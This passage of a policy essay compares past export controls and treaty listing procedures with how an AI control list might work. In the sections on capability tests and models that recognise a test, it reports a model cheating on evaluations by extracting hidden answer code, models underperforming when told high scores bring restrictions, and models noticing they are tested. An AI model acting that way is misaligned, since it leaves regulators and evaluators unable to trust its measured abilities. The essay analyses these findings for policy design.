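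In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. This changed less than the industry had hoped. The 40-bit limit stayed, but companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys.

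Clinton's order also ruled out the usual argument for decontrol, which is foreign availability. Under US export rules, this means that a country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. The order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad.

In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinated their export controls, stopped restricting exports of encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. It also set a 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption software, which its rules had not previously restricted, so the agreement tightened controls in some countries. By then a 56-bit key offered little protection against a well-funded attacker. Five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had shown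 that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find such a key in 56 hours.

The main relaxation came in January 2000, when the United States let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let people post publicly available source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Wassenaar dropped its 64-bit limit later that year.

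Foreign competition had weakened the case for the old rules. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Software was also hard to contain. Copies of Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption in ordinary web browsers.

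The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government announced its new policy that September, before any rehearing. More than half of the House of Representatives had also co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

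Foreign availability alone cannot explain the change, because the government knew about foreign products in 1996 and decided to disregard them. By 1999 it also faced a court defeat, pressure from Congress and an industry with far more to lose. An AI treaty that relied on such pressure would probably exempt large companies' products first, and might never exempt an open research tool with no sponsor.

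The old limits continued to do damage after they were lifted. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the government lost by relaxing the limits, so they cannot judge whether it waited too long. But the 40-bit limit was plainly doing little to keep strong encryption from a foreign government that wanted it.

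### Raising the limit on computers

The United States kept its control on computers but repeatedly raised the threshold, which it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figures below are the limits above which a company needed a licence to sell a computer to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date of change or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
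|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as officials tried to keep up with ordinary business machines. A fixed limit would soon have covered office servers that buyers could get anywhere, and a buyer who wanted more power could link several smaller computers together.

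Regular increases in the performance limit kept the licensing system manageable, but they also made it harder to say what the control was for. If a 10,000-MTOPS computer could help design a weapon in 1996, it could still do so in 2002. The higher limit meant that officials no longer expected to stop anyone from getting one, even if they still thought it was dangerous. Decontrol was not permanent either. In October 2022 the United States imposed new controls on the advanced chips used for AI, with different measures of performance.

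### The US control on AI model weights

In January 2025 BIS tried to build this kind of adjustment into a control on AI. Its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) calls this the first US export control on AI models. Exporters would have needed a licence for most destinations, and BIS would normally have refused it. The rule even applied to a Chinese company transferring its own model to another company in China, if it had trained the model on chips subject to US controls.

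According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry did not cover weights that a developer had already published. It also excluded closed models built on published weights, if the further training stayed below a set amount, and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most.

If the largest published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt from the control despite exceeding the threshold. Publishing a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then have decontrolled every closed model below that figure, without a committee or a vote.

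This turned foreign availability into a formula and would have spared companies years of lobbying. However, training compute was a poor measure of what the published model could do. A developer could have used a lot of compute to train a mediocre model and published it, which would have lifted controls on a much more capable closed model trained with less. The formula could also only loosen controls, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

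BIS believed that no model met the criteria when it issued the rule, so the entry began as an empty list. The entry was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule and announced that it was rescinding it, calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect, so the licence requirement remained in the regulations even though the government had said it would not enforce it.

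A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally withdrew the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This should mean that 4E091 is gone too. The new rule restricts access to computing power instead. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

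The government had meanwhile controlled two models without using 4E091. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted Mythos 5 partners.

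Anthropic argued that other models could find the same software flaws, which it called "relatively simple", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. This was in effect an argument from availability, though the company also defended its safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. The government revised its decision in under three weeks, far faster than the Stockholm parties did over UV-328, but the decision did not show other developers what they would have to prove to get a control lifted.

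### When a dangerous model is everywhere

Once thousands of people have copied an open-weight model, whether a government should stop controlling it depends on how the model causes harm.

An export control meant to keep a capability from one hostile state or skilled group loses most of its value once that state or group can download an equivalent. This was largely true of encryption, because a foreign government needed only one good product. If the harm grows with the number of users, as with fraud, a partial control can still help. It may be worth keeping a model out of popular apps even if determined criminals can run it themselves. The Stockholm Convention takes this approach to PCBs, which were in electrical equipment all over the world when governments listed them. Governments banned new production and set deadlines of 2025 for taking the equipment out of use and 2028 for dealing with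 the waste.

Wide availability is therefore a good reason to stop licensing copies of a file, but a weaker reason to abandon every duty connected with it. A treaty could drop its export ban on an open-weight model and still require hosting companies to watch for misuse. It could also tighten controls on something a user would need to cause harm with the model's answers, such as made-to-order DNA. These alternatives have drawbacks too, and governments should have to justify them separately, because otherwise they could use the failure of one control as an excuse for a broader one.

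A removal test for AI could ask the review committee four questions:

1. **Was the original finding wrong, or has it gone out of date?** If independent tests show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or new defences have made the ability much less harmful, the item should come off.
2. **Can the people the control is meant to stop already get the same ability elsewhere?** The committee should compare what the models can do in tests, not how much compute went into them. It should also check that those people could actually run the alternative.
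3. **Does the control still reduce or delay harm?** A delay of six months may be worth having if software companies can use it to fix the flaws a model would find.
4. **Would a narrower control, or one on something else, do the remaining work at a lower cost?** If so, the committee should recommend a replacement along with the removal.

A "yes" to the second question would not be enough by itself. Otherwise a developer could end the controls on its own model by publishing it, and a thief could do the same with a stolen one. The committee would also need to ask whether the second model was itself subject to controls, because two listed models should not each be grounds for lifting the controls on the other.

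Any member state or affected developer should be able to request a review, and the committee should carry one out every year or so even if nobody asks. Removal should need the same majority as listing. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, since a minority large enough to block a renewal could then end a control that most governments wanted to keep. Governments could loosen controls in steps, as CITES does, by first replacing a ban with a reporting duty and watching what happens. But that works only for models that stay on a developer's servers, because permission to publish the weights cannot be temporary. The committee should therefore demand much stronger evidence before recommending publication than before letting more customers use a closed model.

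## How long listing takes, compared with the pace of AI

Governments listed the plastic additive UV-328 under the Stockholm Convention three years after its nomination. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs), a group of chemicals used in metalworking and plastics, took eleven years. These figures exclude the years before nomination and the wait between the vote to list a chemical and the ban taking legal effect.

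A full measurement of how long listing takes would run from when a hazard is recognized, through nomination and decision, to when the listing takes legal effect. Published figures usually cover only part of this period, so figures for different treaties may not be comparable.

The time before nomination is the hardest to measure, because people disagree about when a hazard counts as recognised. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025), a review of 101 publications on environmental delays, reports that global action came 13 years after the first scientific publication on damage to the ozone layer, but 55 to 58 years after the first publications on PCBs, DDT and mercury. These periods run from early science to a treaty, and no listing procedure existed for most of that time. They show how slowly governments can respond to a new kind of hazard, but not how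 long a review committee takes.

### Stockholm listings since 2009

The table covers all 25 chemicals or groups that governments have added to the convention. The decision dates and effective dates up to 2022 come from the UK government's record of the amendments.

| Chemicals | Nominated | COP decision | Legal effect for most parties | Years from nomination to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlordecone, hexabromobiphenyl, lindane, PFOS, pentaBDE | 2005 | May 2009 | 26 August 2010 | 4 |
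| Alpha-HCH, beta-HCH, octaBDE, pentachlorobenzene | 2006 | May 2009 | 26 August 2010 | 3 |
| Endosulfan | 2007 | April 2011 | 27 October 2012 | 4 |
| HBCDD | 2008 | May 2013 | 26 November 2014 | 5 |
| Hexachlorobutadiene, pentachlorophenol, polychlorinated naphthalenes | 2011 | May 2015 | 15 December 2016 | 4 |
| SCCPs | 2006 | May 2017 | 18 December 2018 | 11 |
| DecaBDE | 2013 | May 2017 | 18 December 2018 | 4 |
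| Dicofol | 2013 | May 2019 | 3 December 2020 | 6 |
| PFOA | 2015 | May 2019 | 3 December 2020 | 4 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | June 2022 | 16 November 2023 | 5 |
| Methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | May 2023 | 26 February 2025 | 4 |
| UV-328 | 2020 | May 2023 | 26 February 2025 | 3 |
| Chlorpyrifos, MCCPs, long-chain PFCAs | 2021 | May 2025 | One year after formal notice | 4 |

The median time from nomination to decision is four years, with a range of three to eleven. For the 22 listings made before 2025, the median time from nomination to legal effect is five years, with a range of four to twelve. These figures come from subtracting calendar years, so each could be off by several months.

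Weber (2024), in *Production, use and trade of POPs newly listed in the Stockholm Convention*, says the PFHxS listing took effect on 28 August 2023, eleven weeks before the date in the British record. The earlier date appears to be when the EU's own ban on PFHxS began to apply.

The median covers only reviews that ended in a listing. It leaves out the brominated dioxins, which are still under review and cannot be listed before 2029. The problem would be much worse for the Rotterdam Convention, where the same measure would leave out chrysotile asbestos, whose listing governments have been blocking since 2006.

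SCCPs took unusually long to list, even compared with other chemicals that governments nominated at the same time. The Stockholm Convention's *Short-chained chlorinated paraffins proposal* (2006) is dated 26 July. That December the EPA, the US environmental regulator, published a notice naming SCCPs and four other chemicals then under review. Governments listed the other four in 2009.

### Science, meetings and legal notice

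The length of a Stockholm review depends partly on how much the experts disagree and partly on how often the committee meets. It meets about once a year, and a chemical normally needs a separate meeting for each of the three stages, so even without disagreement the review takes about two years from screening to recommendation. The chemical then has to wait for a COP, then for the UN's formal notice, and then for another year after the notice.

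Four cases show how much these waits can vary. All figures are approximate months.

| Chemical | Screening to recommendation | Recommendation to COP decision | COP decision to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UV-328 | 20 | 7 | 21 |
| Methoxychlor | 28 | 15 | 21 |
| PFHxS | 24 | 32 | 17 |
| SCCPs | 118 | 7 | 19 |

A scientific disagreement caused the long delay for SCCPs. They passed screening in November 2006, and the committee asked for information for the risk profile by 2 February 2007, according to the Stockholm Convention. But the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Short chain chlorinated paraffins* records that the committee did not adopt the profile until its eleventh meeting, in 2015. For almost nine years, members could not agree that the amounts reaching remote places were likely to do significant harm. The committee recommended listing SCCPs within a year of reaching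 agreement.

Companies kept making short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) during the review. Weber cites an estimate that they have made about 8.8 million tonnes since the 1930s, more than of any other industrial chemical on the Stockholm lists, though only part of that dates from the review. Listing may not have ended production either. Weber notes that China and India, which make large quantities of chlorinated paraffins, had not accepted some of the major new listings.

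Once the other three chemicals had passed screening, more than half of the remaining time came after the experts had finished their work. PFHxS is the clearest case. The committee recommended listing it with no exemptions in October 2019, but the pandemic disrupted the next COP and governments did not list it until June 2022. The listing took effect in November 2023, four years after the recommendation.

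The committee recommended listing methoxychlor, an old insecticide, in January 2022, less than five months before the June COP. Because the secretariat must circulate a proposed listing six months in advance, methoxychlor had to wait until the COP in May 2023. IISD reports that the committee recommended two other chemicals in September 2022. One was Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant that had spent an extra year at the risk profile stage because members disputed the evidence of harm. The other was UV-328, which a government had nominated a year after methoxychlor. All three were listed at the May 2023 COP, so finishing the scientific review of methoxychlor eight months earlier did not get it listed any sooner.

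UV-328 was listed quickly partly by luck. The pandemic delayed one committee meeting to January 2022, and the next took place on its usual date that September, so UV-328 went through its last stage in eight months. The speed may have caused problems. Nobody had established where the additive was being used, as the airlines' mistake about their sealants showed, and governments had to reopen the listing two years later.

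The last wait, of 21 months, is partly administrative. Governments adopted the UV-328 listing in May 2023, but the one-year notice period did not start until a formal letter was sent in late February 2024, about nine months later. The notice year is easier to justify, because governments use it to change their laws or opt out.

Delay does most harm when people are already being exposed. IPEN's *Countries Agree to Ban Two Toxic Plastic Chemicals and a Hazardous Pesticide* describes a study of electronic-waste workers in Thailand, released while governments were negotiating. On average, the workers had 40 times as much Dechlorane Plus in their blood as organic farmers nearby. A ban on new production cannot quickly end this exposure, because the workers dismantle old products, but each further year of production adds to the products they will have to dismantle later.

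### Threatened species that wait for protection

Frank and Wilcove (2019), in *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species*, measured a different interval under CITES, one that began when scientists classified a species as threatened, whether or not any government had proposed listing it.

Their sample was 958 species that the IUCN Red List had classified as vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered, at least partly because of international trade. Faunalytics' *Threatened Species Often Wait Years For Legal Protection* says the assessments dated from 1994 to 2013. Frank and Wilcove then checked when each species had entered CITES Appendix I or II, if it had. According to Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019), they found that:

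- 28 per cent were on neither appendix;
- 62 per cent had either waited up to 19 years for a listing or were still waiting, in some cases after 24 years;
- 36 per cent had CITES protection before their Red List assessment.

The 62 per cent includes the unlisted species, so about 34 per cent of the sample received protection late. Princeton's summary overstates the result when it says that two thirds of species wait "close to or more than two decades". The longest wait among the species that governments eventually listed was nineteen years, and Faunalytics describes the typical delay as several years.

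Governments do seem to give some priority to the species under most pressure. Faunalytics reports that they had listed 96 per cent of species with the highest score for harvesting pressure, although many endangered species with slightly lower scores were unlisted.

The study cannot show how many of the missing species belong on the CITES lists. Scott, De Meulenaer and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria for CITES species protection*, objected to treating the 271 unlisted species as a backlog. The Red List measures the risk of extinction from all causes, while CITES has its own criteria for both biology and trade. A species that is losing its forest and is sometimes sold in pet shops may be close to extinction even though trade is not a major threat, and a permit system would do little for it. This is a good reason not to list such species automatically, but it does not explain the delays for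 species that governments did eventually list.

The 36 per cent of species that CITES protected first do not prove that its governments foresee threats better than scientists either. Governments often list a whole family or genus at once, including species that nobody has assessed. They may also have known things that IUCN did not, or IUCN may have lacked the staff to assess the species sooner. Because every species in the sample came from the Red List, the study cannot show how often governments list species that are not threatened.

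A fast listing would not have solved every problem. EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, illustrates the study with the helmeted hornbill, which went from common in 2012 to nearly extinct three years later as demand for its ivory-like beak rose. The collapse shows how quickly a trade can grow and that poachers may ignore a listing, but it is not an example of a late listing, because the bird had been in Appendix I since 1975.

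CITES is fairly quick once a government proposes a listing. Proposals are due 150 days before a conference and listings take effect 90 days after it, so the process takes about 250 days from the deadline, including the conference itself. When a listing takes many years, most of the delay must therefore come from the time before any government made a proposal, from failed votes, and from the gap of about three years between conferences.

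### Emergency and provisional listing

The Stockholm Convention has no emergency route, but other systems can impose controls first and finish the review later.

Under the 1961 narcotics convention, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can require every party to apply Schedule I controls to a newly notified drug while WHO is still assessing it. Under the 1971 convention, each party is only asked to consider provisional controls. Governments have made little use of either provision during the recent wave of synthetic drugs. UNODC received its first report of the opioid isotonitazene in 2019, and the Commission listed it through the ordinary procedure in April 2021.

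The United States had already controlled isotonitazene in August 2020 through temporary scheduling. Under a law passed in 1984, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a drug in the strictest schedule 30 days after publishing a notice, if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA has to consider the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health, but not the other five factors that apply to a permanent listing. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year.

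The DEA has used this power often, with mixed results. In February 2018 it temporarily banned all unlisted fentanyl-related substances as a class. The order should have ended by 2021 at the latest, but Congress kept extending it and made the ban permanent in July 2025. By then the emergency ban had lasted more than seven years, and no one had completed the normal review for the whole class. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would ban two compounds in kratom, a plant that some people use to treat pain or opioid withdrawal. It withdrew the plan that October after users, scientists and members of Congress objected. The 30-day notice had given them a chance to respond before the ban took effect.

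Britain has had a similar power since 2011. After consulting their scientific advisers, ministers can ban a drug for up to a year while the advisers consider a permanent ban. Ministers first used the power in April 2012 against methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. The advisers finished their review before the ban expired, as intended, and Parliament made the ban permanent the following February.

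CITES can also change its lists by post between conferences. For most species, the timetable allows 60 days for comments, 30 days for objections and another 90 days before the change takes effect, or about six months if nobody objects. If a party objects and fewer than half of the parties vote by post within 60 days, the proposal goes to the next conference. Governments have rarely used this procedure. The turnout rule may be one reason, since a government that opposes a proposal can object and hope that too few others vote.

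National routes are the fastest of these, and so far that has been true for AI too. The US government's letter of June 2026 restricted two of Anthropic's models immediately, while the new Novichok entries in the chemical weapons treaty took effect 600 days after the first proposal. A national agency can act fast because it doesn't need other governments to agree, but its order may not apply to a developer in another country.

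### How fast AI changes during a review

A chemical stays the same during review. If SCCPs persisted in sediment in 2006, they still did in 2017, so the committee could use studies from any of those years. A committee reviewing AI would have to assess systems that developers kept replacing.

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures one aspect of this change by estimating each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

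METR estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which uses an 80 per cent success rate. Four months is therefore a reasonable middle figure for the recent doubling time.

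The number of doublings during a review is the length of the review divided by the doubling time. If the doubling time is four months, a five-year review spans 15 doublings (60 months ÷ 4 months).

| Procedure | Length | If horizons double every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, deadline for proposals to legal effect | 250 days | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Novichoks, first proposal to legal effect | 600 days | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
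| Stockholm median, nomination to decision | 4 years | 16.4 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Stockholm median, nomination to legal effect | 5 years | 20.5 | 15 | 8.6 |

These numbers cannot show what models will do in 2031, because three defensible readings of recent data give very different answers. Fifteen doublings in five years would multiply the horizon by about 33,000, taking it from one hour to 16 years of a person's full-time work. A doubling time of seven months would multiply it by about 380 over the same period, and one of 89 days by about 1.5 million. The trend could also slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

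In May 2026, METR said that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that level. Most of the tasks involve software, so a longer horizon on them does not show how much better a model has become at helping someone make a nerve agent.

Scores on a mathematics test have also risen quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, 14 months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors in the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. The errors may have lowered the early score, but they are unlikely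 to explain most of the rise.

Those 14 months are shorter than the 21 months between the vote on UV-328 and its listing taking legal effect. If governments had based a listing on such a test, models could have gone from failing almost every problem to solving almost all of them between the vote and the date the controls applied. The committee could still use the test to check whether a model had the ability, but could no longer use it to identify the most capable of several models.

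### The time before a capability is openly available

If a committee lists abilities instead of individual models, counting doublings overstates the problem. The existing entry would cover a new model as soon as tests showed that it had the listed ability, however many doublings had taken place.

It is more useful to compare the length of a review with the time before anyone can download a model with the dangerous ability. As long as only closed models have the ability, a late listing can still work, because the few companies that control access can add safeguards or withdraw the models. Nobody can withdraw a comparable model once its developer has published the weights.

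Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Every ordinary treaty procedure takes longer than that. Under the Stockholm timetable, the committee might not have met to screen the nomination by then. Under CITES, the 90 days between the vote and legal effect would take up three of the four months, even if governments voted on the day a new ability appeared. Only an emergency order like the DEA's, with its 30-day notice, would fit comfortably within four months.

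The four-month lag for open-weight models is an average for general ability, so it may be wrong for a particular danger. An open-weight developer could remove material on pathogens from the training data, which might delay a biological ability by much longer. Another might reach a narrow ability first, with no lag. The treaty could also lengthen the lag if governments required testing before publication, because developers might then hold back the weights of a dangerous model until the committee had decided. In that case, the review could safely take longer.

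It is also uncertain when to start counting. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so a committee with access to internal tests would have more than four months. A committee that had to wait for outside researchers to test the public version would have less. Early access could save as much time as a faster vote, and would give experts more time to examine the evidence.

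Delay also does harm differently with AI than with most pollutants. Hocherman and colleagues cite a model of mercury pollution in which each five-year delay in cutting emissions reduces the benefit of the policy by 14 per cent, because mercury already released keeps circulating. Governments that act late still get most of the benefit. With an open-weight model, most of the benefit of controlling it could be lost on the day it is published. A review might prevent that if it finished a week before publication, but finishing a week afterwards would be little better than finishing a year afterwards.

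## What an AI control list would list

A slow review would do less damage if existing entries covered new AI systems as soon as they appeared. That would depend on whether governments chose to list abilities, named models, training methods or amounts of training compute.

| Unit | How officials tell what it covers | Main way round it | Harmless activity it covers | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
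| Capability | Test the system | Get a low score, or add better tools after the test | Defensive and scientific work that needs the same ability | Models outgrow the test |
| Model | Check names, records and parameter files | Release an equivalent model under another name | Every ordinary use of the model | Rival models as good or better |
| Training method | Inspect code and interview researchers | Work in secret, or use an unlisted method | Ordinary research on cheaper or better AI | New methods |
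| Training compute | Count chips, running time and operations | Train more efficiently, or use more compute to run the model | Large models without the dangerous ability | Falling compute needs |

### Capabilities and the tests that measure them

An entry for a hacking ability could read like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> Any AI system that takes control of at least five of the agency's ten current test networks without human help, in the most effective set-up available to its users.

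This wording is close to the harm governments want to prevent, and it applies to any developer's system, regardless of training method. The clause about the set-up is necessary because the same model can get very different scores under different set-ups.

A model's test score can vary widely with the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize runs the test, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, which does not measure danger. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense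 long sessions. A treaty that listed every model scoring above 80 per cent would have included Astra only if it used the second harness's result. Even within the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same kind of change had raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. A developer has good reason to look for such settings when a high score brings good publicity, but it would have a reason to leave them off if a high score brought export controls.

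ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other harness shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A control list needs the second kind of result, since a criminal will use whatever works best. But somebody may write a better harness after the agency has cleared a model, so a clearance could not be permanent.

Testers must also decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

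| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. An entry for models with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, would have covered Sol under two of the three treatments. METR's usual rule makes sense for estimating how much honest work a model can do. But in a test of hacking, breaking into the hidden files may be the ability that worries governments. The agency would need to settle the rule before testing, or each side would argue for the treatment that suited it. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores would be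 weak support for a legal decision for or against OpenAI.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models notice that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 said so in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation. *SayDo* (2026) studied models that control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-exchange episodes and 6 per cent of episodes in which it acted step by step.

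The effect of suspecting a test on behaviour is less clear. One of the models in *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others, but the study found no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be right, but guessed that the testers probably wanted the task done and did it.

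A listing test would give a model a more specific reason to do badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models in some experiments scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. These experiments show that models can do this, but not how often they would in a real review. Training against deception may not solve the problem. *The Evaluation Differential* describes OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

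A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one. Low scores are more informative if the developer gives testers access to the model's full reasoning and to a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR. A treaty could disregard low scores obtained without that access.

### Dangerous to whom, and compared with what

How much an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on who is asking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes automated tests, probing by experts, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI. LAB-Bench, an automated test, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. A high score shows that a model has a lot of biological knowledge, but not whether a trained virologist would learn anything new from it or whether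 a beginner could use it, which a trial with novices measures.

Developers set their risk thresholds differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models in the "High" category for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, "High" in biology meant giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In Google DeepMind's framework of the same year, the threshold depended on whether a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. A model could meet one threshold and not the other, so if a treaty accepted each developer's own classification, two equally dangerous models could end up under different rules.

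Governments could fix the person and the comparison in the entry, but they could not keep the same test for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain why with a simple model of test scores:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The curve is steepest there, so a listing threshold near 50 per cent best separates models of similar capability. Near 100 per cent, a large difference in capability barely changes the score.

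Once most leading models score near the top of a test, the agency needs a harder one, and switching could move the threshold without anyone noticing. Ho and colleagues suggest a way to prevent this. They put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by using models that had taken several of the same tests. An agency could likewise run a dozen models on its old and new tests and work out which new score matches the old threshold. But this method reduces each model to one number, which can miss particular strengths. Claude models did better on a coding test than their general capability predicted, and a model could be unusually good at something dangerous in the same way.

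### Named models

An entry for a model could be very short:

> [Model name], in every version released by [developer] before [date], including all copies of its parameters.

If a control list names models, a cloud company or a website that hosts models can check for those names far more easily than it can run a month of tests. Naming models also suits emergencies. The US government named two of Anthropic's models when it restricted them in June 2026.

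But a product name can cover more than one model. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and OpenAI gave METR two versions of one of them, Sol. It is also unclear how much a copy must change to count as a new model. An entry for a general-purpose model would cover everything people do with it, so a control aimed at hackers would disrupt the work of translators and accountants too.

The biggest drawback is that rivals catch up quickly. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. The tenth model was therefore about four months behind the first. If governments had listed the leading model, nine near-equivalents would have stayed legal, and its developer could fairly have complained.

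A list of model names alone would need constant additions. A better approach would be to list abilities and keep a public register of the models that testers have found to have them. Hosting companies could check the register, and a developer could not escape control by renaming a model.

### Training methods and restricted research

Governments could list a training method before anyone had used it to build a dangerous system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, has proposed restrictions of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a treaty to limit both large training runs and research that would lead towards such AI.

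A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has more detail on the research list. Its Article VIII restricts five kinds of work:

- better methods for creating frontier models;
- methods for training models on scattered computers or consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

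An international agency would classify each activity as Banned or as Controlled, which means that governments must monitor it. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the boundaries immediately, but a 15-member council would have to approve any change lasting more than 30 days. Governments would penalise violations. The agency could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside some organisations.

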